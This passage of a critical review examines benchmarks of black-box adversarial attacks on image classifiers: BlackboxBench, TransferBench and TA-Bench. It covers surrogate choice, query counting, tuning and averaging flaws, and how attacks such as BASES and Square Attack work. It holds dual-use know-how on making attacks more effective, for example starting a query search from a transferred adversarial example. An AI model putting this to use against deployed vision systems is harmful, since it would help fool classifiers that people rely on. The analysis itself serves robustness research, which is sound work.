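| Parsimonious | No | 27% | 100% |
| NES | No | Not stated | 79% |

At 1/255, MCG had the highest success rate of any attack, 31%, and Square Attack matched it. These rates are rounded, so P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack could have beaten Square Attack only by less than one percentage point. If the target was ResNet-50, which classifies roughly 760 of 1,000 ImageNet images correctly, that is fewer than eight images. At 32/255, 15 of the 16 attacks succeeded on every image, so the surrogate attacks beat only NES.

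The claim may still be true between these two limits, where Zheng and colleagues plot the results without stating the values. Surrogates could also have saved queries at the limits themselves, but this test reports only success rates, so it would not have measured that. At 32/255, only query counts could have separated most of the attacks.

A surrogate might have helped little at 1/255 because few images have an adversarial example that close. The benchmark does not include an attack with full access to the target, which would show how many do. If such an attack succeeded on 35% of images, the black-box attacks would have succeeded on nearly every image they could, whereas a 90% success rate would mean that both MCG and Square Attack missed many such images.

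### Equal settings do not mean equal tuning

BlackboxBench tested the score-based attacks on the same images and targets, with the same perturbation limits and query budgets. All of them had access to complete scores and processed one image at a time. This is much better than comparing numbers from separate papers, where any of these conditions could differ.

The benchmark also has a common rule for choosing each attack's hyperparameters. If the attack's original paper recommends values, Zheng and colleagues use them. Otherwise they search for values that work well on the given dataset and surrogate, then keep them fixed across attack settings.

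A common rule can still suit some attacks better than others, and the original settings are not always the best, as Lord and colleagues found for P-RGF. In BlackboxBench, NES uses the same step size and 15 random directions in all eight combinations of dataset, goal and norm. SimBA uses the same frequency settings for CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, as for ImageNet images, which are seven times as wide. An attack whose original paper covered both datasets and both norms is more likely to run with settings that suit it.

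Zheng and colleagues do not say which models they used to search for missing settings or how many queries the search took. If they used the target models, some attacks benefited from queries that are not included in their query counts.

### What did the five surrogate attacks have?

Nine of the score-based attacks need nothing prepared in advance, and the other seven rely on networks of some kind. The supplement to the benchmark lists settings for 13 of the 16 attacks but leaves out most of what a reader would need to know about the surrogates:

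| Attack | Networks it uses | Settings listed |
|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | Pretrained generative network | Network design |
| NP-Attack | Network that models the structure of pictures | Search settings |
| Subspace Attack | Surrogates | None |
| P-RGF | Surrogate | None |
| BASES | Ensemble of surrogates | None |
| CG-Attack | Generator trained with a surrogate | Generator's design and training settings, but no surrogate |
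| MCG | Trained generator and surrogate | Switches for fine-tuning, with the fields for generator and surrogate left blank |

Zheng and colleagues write that readers can reproduce all of the results with the listed configurations, but the list is not sufficient for the five attacks with surrogates. The README in the BlackboxBench code repository does not supply the missing details, because it lists only seven score-based attacks, none with a surrogate. The README may be out of date, since the same seven appear in an earlier description of the benchmark by SRIBD, a research institute in Shenzhen. Zheng and colleagues list all 16 attacks on the project's website.

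BASES needs several surrogates, while P-RGF in its original form needs only one. If BlackboxBench ran them in these forms, they had unequal resources. MCG and P-RGF may also have had unequal resources, so MCG's narrow lead could come from its generator, a better surrogate or more surrogates.

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of attack. The BlackboxBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 gives transfer results for four surrogates. In one setting, the basic iterative attack I-FGSM fooled a wide residual network on 56% of images with VGG-19, the best of the four surrogates in that test, and on 19% with Inception-v3. But VGG-19 was the worst surrogate when Bayesian Attack, which samples many variants of its surrogate, was used against a PyramidNet. The attack succeeded on 44% of images with VGG-19 and on 88% with a DenseNet. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark of transfer attacks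 with several surrogates, criticises earlier evaluations for ignoring how the choice of surrogate affects results.

Zheng and colleagues also don't state what data the surrogates were trained on for the score-based attacks, though they confirm that surrogates and targets shared training data in their study of transfer between architectures. The targets are standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, so the surrogates were probably trained on the same datasets, which would make this a closed-set test. If so, the ranking applies to the conditions in which surrogates should be most useful. When Feng and colleagues removed the shared training data, SignHunter needed fewer queries than P-RGF.

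BlackboxBench takes its 1,000 ImageNet test images from the validation set. If CG-Attack's or MCG's generator was trained on validation images, as TREMBA's was, its training set might include some of the test images. Zheng and colleagues do not say what data the generators were trained on or whether the test images were excluded.

### Were all of the queries counted?

Zheng and colleagues do not mention setup queries, either in the average query number or separately. This probably makes no difference for P-RGF, because a downloaded surrogate needs no setup queries. The effect on MCG is less clear, because MCG changes its surrogate during the attack to imitate the target.

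According to BlackboxBench, MCG fine-tunes the surrogate on "historical information" and the current task. This history may contain only earlier queries about the same image, which would all be included in that image's query count. If it also includes queries about previous images, MCG's average query count would depend on the number and order of the images.

Processing one picture at a time does not rule this out, because a program can keep the updated surrogate for the next picture. MCG's "finetune_reload" setting is switched on. Its name suggests that the program restores saved weights at some point, but the supplement does not specify when. Restoring them before every picture would remove the problem.

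Zheng and colleagues also do not say which existing attack MCG uses for its final search. If it was Square Attack, comparing MCG with Square Attack would mean comparing the same search with and without preparation. That would help show how much the generator and surrogate contribute, but not that MCG has a better search.

### Transfer attacks had named surrogates

Zheng and colleagues give much more detail about the transfer attacks. On ImageNet, most of these used ResNet-50 as their only surrogate, while attacks designed to combine several models used five: ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. The strongest untargeted attack overall was SIA, which applies different transformations to different parts of the image. Its lead is impressive because it used only ResNet-50, while some of its rivals used all five surrogates.

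The benchmark's averaging method gave those rivals a further advantage. It reports the mean success rate over 17 targets, including the surrogates, even though fooling a model with adversarial examples made on that same model is not a transfer attack. Surrogates can account for about 6 percentage points of the average for an attack that uses one (1/17) and about 29 for an attack that uses five (5/17).

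Counting the surrogate as a target raises the mean success rates in the CIFAR-10 results on the BlackboxBench leaderboard. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, I-FGSM has a mean of 28.8% over nine targets, including 100% on ResNet-50 itself. Without that target, its mean falls to 19.9%, while Bayesian Attack's falls only from 82.1% to 79.9%. Bayesian Attack ranks higher either way, but including the surrogate makes I-FGSM look considerably better than it should.

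The same average makes it harder to judge combinations of attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs. The best pair, which joined SIA to an attack with five surrogates, had a success rate of 78.5%, compared with an average of 75.1% for all pairs that include SIA. But if it fooled all five of its surrogates on every image, its mean over the other 12 targets was about 69.5%. The pairs with one surrogate may have done better or worse on those 12, so we can't tell from the published averages whether the additional surrogates helped.

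### The link between the benchmark and MCG

Baoyuan Wu, the corresponding author of BlackboxBench, also co-authored MCG, CG-Attack, SignFlip and the RND defence. The benchmark's other four authors are not listed on the MCG or CG-Attack papers. The benchmark's reference list shows Wu's co-authorships, and the project's website presents CG-Attack as one of the laboratory's own works.

Shared authorship is common for benchmarks and does not mean the results are wrong. The leading label-only attack (CISA), the two leading transfer attacks (SIA and Bayesian Attack) and P-RGF all came from other groups. But researchers usually know best how to tune their own methods, and tuning can change a ranking, so the blank fields in MCG's settings matter more than they would for an attack in the middle of the table.

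### Which claims do the results support?

Conditions were most closely matched among the nine score-based attacks that need no prepared networks. A better surrogate or more training data cannot explain why Square Attack outperformed the other random-search attacks, or why SignHunter outperformed NES, Bandits and ZO-signSGD, though differences in tuning might. An attacker without surrogates has good reason to try Square Attack and SignHunter first.

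The benchmark also supports the claim that attacks with surrogates can save many queries when the target is an ordinary classifier that returns all its scores. Four such attacks from several research groups performed best, so the finding does not depend on MCG alone. However, the finding applies only to each attack together with its networks, and to surrogates that were probably trained on the same data as the target. Zheng and colleagues did not test P-RGF's estimator without its prior, so the benchmark does not show how much the surrogate contributed to that attack.

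The evidence for ranking MCG first, ahead of P-RGF, is weaker because the two may have used different surrogates and MCG may have reused earlier answers. The results do not show that MCG, P-RGF, BASES or CG-Attack searches better than Square Attack would with the same surrogates, because BlackboxBench has no attack like Hybrid-Square, which starts Square Attack from a transferred adversarial example.

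Zheng and colleagues studied combinations only of transfer attacks because, they reason, research on query-based attacks concentrates on designing better searches under limited feedback and query budgets. But all the score-based attacks in their code begin with a block that chooses the starting point. Square Attack and SignHunter could therefore use the same surrogates as MCG and P-RGF by starting from a transferred adversarial image, without changing how they search.

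## Do queries add anything to a well-chosen set of surrogates?

An attacker with good surrogates may have little use for the target's scores. *TransferBench*, a benchmark by Brau, Pintor and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), tested this on attacks that create adversarial examples on an ensemble, a set of surrogates attacked together, and then refine the examples with target queries. A baseline that queried the target only to check whether an example worked did better than these attacks. This finding is convincing for attacks that only adjust each surrogate's weight, but attacks that search over the image itself can still gain a great deal from scores if they have thousands of queries and the surrogates transfer poorly.

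### What earlier tests left out

Brau and colleagues name three biases in earlier evaluations of ensemble attacks:

- The surrogates were favourable, and researchers did not examine how their choice of surrogates affected the results.
- The targets were weak, because the tests left out robust classifiers, which are built to resist adversarial examples.
- Nobody had tested whether refinement was necessary, since the comparisons had no baseline that ignored the target's scores.

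These biases can reinforce one another. If the surrogates resemble an ordinary, undefended target, most adversarial examples will fool it before any refinement. Without a surrogate-only baseline, a paper can then credit the queries with successes that came from the surrogates.

The attacks also used very different numbers of surrogates in their original papers. According to the *TransferBench* slides, Subspace Attack, Hybrid Batch Attacks and DSA (2024) used three surrogates each. SimBA-ODS, GFCS and GAA (2024) used four, DSWEA (2025) used ten, and BASES used 20.

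*TransferBench* has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the project page counts 16. It includes 15 attacks and 11 target models, and every attack has the same query budget. The settings belong to three scenarios:

| Scenario | Surrogates | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | Similar architecture to the target | Ordinary |
| Heterogeneous | Different architecture from the target | Ordinary |
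| Robust-homogeneous | Similar architecture to the target | Robust |

According to the *TransferBench* poster, attack success was high when the surrogates resembled the target and fell sharply when they came from other families of networks. With mismatched surrogates, the published attacks did worse than the baselines. Brau and colleagues conclude that similarity between surrogates and target explains most of the gains that researchers had credited to their algorithms, and that attacking robust models remains an open problem.

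The most informative baseline is the "naïve average", which gives every surrogate the same fixed weight but still queries the target to check whether an example has succeeded. The abstract reports little or no benefit from refinement over such baselines, while the poster states that refinement never improved on the naïve average.

The naïve average still benefits from queries, because an attacker who can test several examples on the target and stop at the first success has an advantage over one who must commit to a single example. But this attacker only needs to know whether the label changed. If refinement adds nothing, the scores add nothing either, and hiding them gives the owner little protection against this kind of attack.

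### How BASES searches

BASES shows why the two uses of a query are hard to separate. Cai, Song and colleagues introduced it in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*. Where most attacks search over pixels, BASES searches over the weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ of its $N$ surrogates. For a given set of weights, it creates the picture that minimises the weighted loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathcal{L}(f_i(x),y^*)$$

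within the perturbation limit. Here $f_i$ is a surrogate, $y^*$ is the class the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the surrogate outputs that class. Creating the picture takes a series of gradient steps on the surrogates and no target queries. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Give every surrogate the weight $1/N$, create a picture and send it to the target.
2. If the picture fails, choose one surrogate. Make one copy of the weights in which that surrogate counts for more and another in which it counts for less, and rescale each copy to add up to 1.
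3. Create a picture for each copy and query the target about both.
4. Keep the weights whose picture has the lower loss on the target, then go on to another surrogate.

BASES can work with so few queries because it searches over one weight per surrogate instead of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 picture. This also limits the attack, because if no mixture of the surrogates produces a picture that fools the target, more queries won't help.

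Cai and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like pictures with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. BASES had 20 surrogates and was allowed up to 50 queries, while the other attacks were allowed up to 500. The table gives success rates and mean queries.

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 49.0%, 261 queries | 49.7%, 266 queries | 42.7%, 270 queries |
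| TREMBA | 89.2%, 92 queries | 90.5%, 70 queries | 85.1%, 100 queries |
| GFCS | 89.1%, 101 queries | 95.2%, 76 queries | 92.9%, 86 queries |
| BASES | 95.9%, 3.0 queries | 99.4%, 1.8 queries | 99.7%, 1.8 queries |

BASES's mean of 3.0 queries on VGG-19 must exclude failures, because at 50 queries each they would contribute about 2 to the mean and leave less than one query for each success. If every failure counts as 500 queries, BASES still leads, with its mean on VGG-19 rising to about 23, compared with 136 for TREMBA and 145 for GFCS.

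### What did the pool contribute?

In a smaller test on 100 pictures, BASES's first attempt, which used equal weights and therefore no feedback, fooled VGG-19 in 54% of targeted attacks. After 50 queries the success rate was 96%. If the same proportions held in the larger test, where successful attacks averaged 3.0 queries, more than half of the successes would have taken one query and the rest would have averaged about 5.6.

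An attack that stops after 5.6 queries has completed between two and three rounds, and each round adjusts one weight. In a typical success that needed more than one query, BASES had therefore tried changing two or three of its 20 weights. It could have learned very little about which mixture of surrogates suited the target, though it had tested four or five new images.

New pictures can produce successes by chance. Suppose that every picture had an independent 54% chance of fooling the target. Four of them would be enough for a success rate of

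$$1-0.46^4\approx 95.5\%$$

which is almost what BASES achieved. Real attempts on the same image are not independent, since an image that resists one picture will often resist the next, so random changes would take longer than this. The calculation doesn't show that the feedback was useless. It does show that a rise from 54% to 96% isn't evidence for refinement until someone compares it with the same number of unrefined attempts.

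Cai and colleagues compared their search with one that had full access to the target and used the exact gradient of its loss to update the weights. The results were similar, so querying one weight at a time loses little compared with perfect information about the weights. However, both versions used feedback, so random changes to the weights could have worked just as well.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a test without refinement. They ran BASES against VGG-19 as a local stand-in, saved the perturbation from each round, and tried the saved perturbations in order on six other classifiers that returned only labels. The attacker used the target's answers only to decide when to stop. These targeted attacks fooled five of the six classifiers on almost all of the 100 pictures. On the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L/16, success rose from 18% with the first perturbation to 63% by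 the end.

This gain of 45 percentage points is about as large as the gain on VGG-19, where BASES did use the target's scores. Because the targets differ, comparing the two gains can't show exactly how much the scores help. But repeated attempts clearly helped, even though the target's responses didn't influence the next picture.

The pool also suited the main targets well. It contained VGG-13 and VGG-16 for attacks on VGG-19, two DenseNets for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. In *TransferBench*'s terms, each target had closely related surrogates, although the pool as a whole was varied.

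Cai and colleagues found that larger pools worked better. Four surrogates did poorly on all three targets, while ten reached 98% on DenseNet-121 and 20 reached 100%. The pool of four (VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet) had no DenseNet or ResNeXt, whereas the pool of ten had one of each. For the DenseNet and ResNeXt targets, the larger pool was therefore also more similar to the target. Similarity does not explain all of the improvement, because the pool of four did poorly on VGG-19 even though it included the related VGG-16.

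Query counts leave out this advantage and the computation behind each query. On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, creating one image took 2.4 seconds with four surrogates and 18 seconds with 20. With 20 surrogates, three queries take nearly a minute of local computation, and 50 take 15 minutes. BASES replaces many queries that need little computation with a few that need much more. This suits an attacker with a strict query limit very well, but it doesn't show that the search over weights is better than the search in GFCS.

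BASES also did well against Google Cloud Vision, whose labels differ from ImageNet's. With a slightly lower perturbation limit of 12/255, it changed the top label of 91 of 100 pictures, using a mean of 2.9 queries. Huang and Zhang had reported eight queries for TREMBA in a similar test. A large pool can be useful against an unfamiliar service, at least for untargeted attacks. But without the success rate on the first query, we also can't tell from this test how much refinement added to what the pool achieved.

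### Mismatched surrogates and robust targets

Ensembles of convolutional networks often transfer well to other convolutional networks but much less well to vision transformers. Tang (2024) observed in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* that success also drops when the ensemble mixes the two types. This is partly because existing ensemble attacks reduce the differences between the perturbations favoured by different surrogates. That can help when the surrogates are alike, but with a mixed ensemble it may discard the perturbation that would have worked.

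The effect of a mismatch is easiest to see with a single surrogate. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and ran them under common settings. Every attack in the table uses a ResNet-50 surrogate and an L-infinity limit of 16/255. MI-FGSM (2018) adds momentum to the basic iterative attack I-FGSM, so each step also follows the directions of earlier steps. AI-FGTM and GRA are later attacks that modify the gradient in other ways.

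| Attack | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| AI-FGTM | 52.9% | 13.2% | 40.5% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

MI-FGSM was four times as successful on VGG-16 as on the transformer. The better attack narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

The adversarially trained model probably looks easier to fool than the transformer, despite being trained as a defence, because of how success is measured. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial example that the target misclassifies, including those made from images it already got wrong. There were probably many of these, because the first three attacks scored within one percentage point of each other on this model but differed widely on VGG-16. If the model misclassified 39% of the images before any attack, MI-FGSM would have fooled it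 on fewer than 3% of the remaining images, and GRA on about 18%.

Researchers can therefore overestimate ensemble attacks by leaving out robust targets, or by including them and counting the targets' own errors as successful attacks. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue that researchers had tested recent black-box attacks mainly against weak defences and that conclusions from those benchmarks do not hold against more robust models.

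A robust target also changes which surrogates are well chosen. Tashiro and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates helped against an adversarially trained target, while an ordinary surrogate made the attack worse. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers for *Defense That Attacks*, and they conclude that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on adversarially trained models. They recommend that evaluations measure this transferability as well as a model's own resistance to attack. A benchmark that pairs robust targets only with ordinary surrogates might therefore understate how effective an ensemble could be.

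### How strong is the surrogate-only baseline?

A weak surrogate-only baseline makes queries look more valuable than they are. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, replacing I-FGSM with GRA raised success on the transformer from 7.5% to 46.3% without adding a surrogate or using query feedback. If a researcher had instead used queries to raise I-FGSM's success to 46.3%, the improvement would have seemed to justify the queries.

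Newer transfer attacks are not always stronger, so publication date is a poor guide to choosing the baseline. Wang and colleagues found that several attacks published after MI-FGSM performed worse than it. AI-FGTM, for example, averaged 36.3% over all the models in their comparison, while MI-FGSM averaged 38.3%. They suspect that some of the original studies made unfair comparisons.

Their average, like BlackboxBench's, is flawed because it includes the surrogate among the targets. FGSM, which takes only one gradient step, averages 30.3%, compared with 27.7% for I-FGSM. Without the surrogate, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%. I-FGSM fools the surrogate, a ResNet-50, almost every time, so including it hides most of I-FGSM's disadvantage on the other targets.

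*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks, and found related problems. Many papers had tested a new idea only on top of I-FGSM, without checking whether standard improvements to the optimiser would bring the same benefit. The best combination of these improvements that Li and colleagues found used momentum, shifted and resized the image, added random noise and dropped random patches of the perturbation. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, it reduced the targets' accuracy to 42.4% on average over ten surrogates. The targets had classified all 5,000 test images correctly before the attack, so it fooled them on 57.6%.

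Adding more techniques to this combination made the attack slightly weaker. When Li and colleagues added input scaling, the targets' accuracy rose to 43.1%, and when they also mixed in other pictures, it rose to 44.1%. A good baseline therefore needs some tuning, just as the query-based attacks do.

Earlier evaluations often fed adversarial images to the target without the usual resizing and cropping, which can also make the surrogate-only baseline look too strong. When Li and colleagues restored these steps, the targets' accuracy under I-FGSM from a ResNet-50 rose from 86.2% to 87.8%, which removed about an eighth of the successful attacks. An attack with feedback might recover some of this loss, because every answer it receives reflects the preprocessing.

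Nearly all transfer evaluations, including TA-Bench, also assume that the surrogate and target share training data. The mismatched settings in *TransferBench* vary the architecture, but if the surrogates and targets are standard classifiers for the same dataset, their training data still match, which helps surrogate-only baselines. Without shared data, attacks that rely on the target's scores might do better by comparison, as SignHunter did in tests by Feng and colleagues.

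TA-Bench runs each attack with ten different surrogates and reports the best, worst and average results, so that one lucky choice of surrogate does not decide the outcome. Vision transformers generally made better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks for attacks that modify the gradient computation. A surrogate-only baseline built from the usual ResNets may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve with other public models.

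### Larger budgets and harder goals

The finding in *TransferBench* is most plausible where the surrogates leave little room for query feedback to improve the attack. In the untargeted attacks by Cai and colleagues, BASES succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with a mean of 1.2 queries, so at most about a fifth of the successes needed more than one query. Transfer attacks can reach similar success rates with little data. Li (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, reports 98.4% average success using only 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so refinement with queries could add at most 1.6 percentage points.

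Queries have more room to help in targeted attacks. Even with 20 surrogates, the first image from BASES failed to reach the target class on VGG-19 in 46% of attacks. The *TransferBench* poster and slides state the result on refinement without separating targeted from untargeted attacks or small budgets from large ones, so they don't show that it holds in each case.

Other experiments show that, with a large budget, queries can add to what a well-chosen set of surrogates achieves. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, reached 100% success in Tashiro and colleagues' targeted test on a ResNet-50, with a mean of 2,317 queries. After its random starting pattern, all of its progress came from the target's scores. If a transfer attack fails on some of the same images, an attacker with thousands of queries can run Square Attack on those images and expect it to succeed on most of them.

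Low query budgets especially hurt attacks that estimate gradients. P-RGF had almost no targeted successes in the comparison by Cai and colleagues, where the 500-query limit allowed only nine ordinary steps of about 52 queries each. With 10,000 queries and a tighter perturbation limit, it succeeded on 65.3% of images in the matched targeted test by Tashiro and colleagues. The targets and surrogates differed, but the contrast shows why a ranking of attacks at 500 queries is weak evidence of their ranking at 10,000.

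GFCS, which uses ODS directions as a backup, is an intermediate case. In the untargeted tests by Lord and colleagues, the backup helped less when the attack had more surrogates. It added up to 60 percentage points to the success rate with one surrogate, but could add no more than 20 with four.

The backup in GFCS is less general than full gradient estimation because its directions come from the surrogates. If the target responds to a pattern that no surrogate responds to, random directions or Square Attack's squares may find it and ODS may not. This would matter most with a mismatched ensemble. Other attacks use queries to search a space learned beforehand. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, DifAttack trains a network to separate an image's adversarial features from its visual content, then uses queries to adjust only the adversarial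 features. A result about ensemble weights does not show how much feedback helps such a search.

### Why BlackboxBench seems to disagree

Zheng and colleagues found in BlackboxBench that score-based attacks with surrogates performed best, which need not contradict these results. Their comparison measures what surrogates add to an attack that already has queries, whereas *TransferBench* measures what queries add to an attack that already has surrogates. Either addition can be large or small regardless of the size of the other.

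Suppose that a score-based search solves every image in a test set but always takes 2,000 queries. A transfer attack with a good ensemble fools the target on 90% of the images at the first attempt. If the attacker tries the transfer first and searches only on the failures, the mean falls to

$$1+0.1\times 2{,}000=201$$

queries. The surrogates have saved about nine tenths of the queries, as a benchmark with a budget of 10,000 would correctly report. The search has also raised the success rate from 90% to 100%. With a budget of 50 queries, the same search never finishes, and the combined attack succeeds on 90% of images, exactly like the transfer attack alone. A benchmark with that budget would correctly report that the search added nothing.

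Hybrid-Square, Suya and colleagues' version of Square Attack with a transfer start, probably resembles this example, with the first query succeeding on most images and the search handling the rest. BASES is also consistent with both benchmarks. It was among the leading attacks in BlackboxBench, where 11 of its 15 rivals had no surrogates, and a good pool of surrogates could have put it there even if adjusting their weights contributed nothing.
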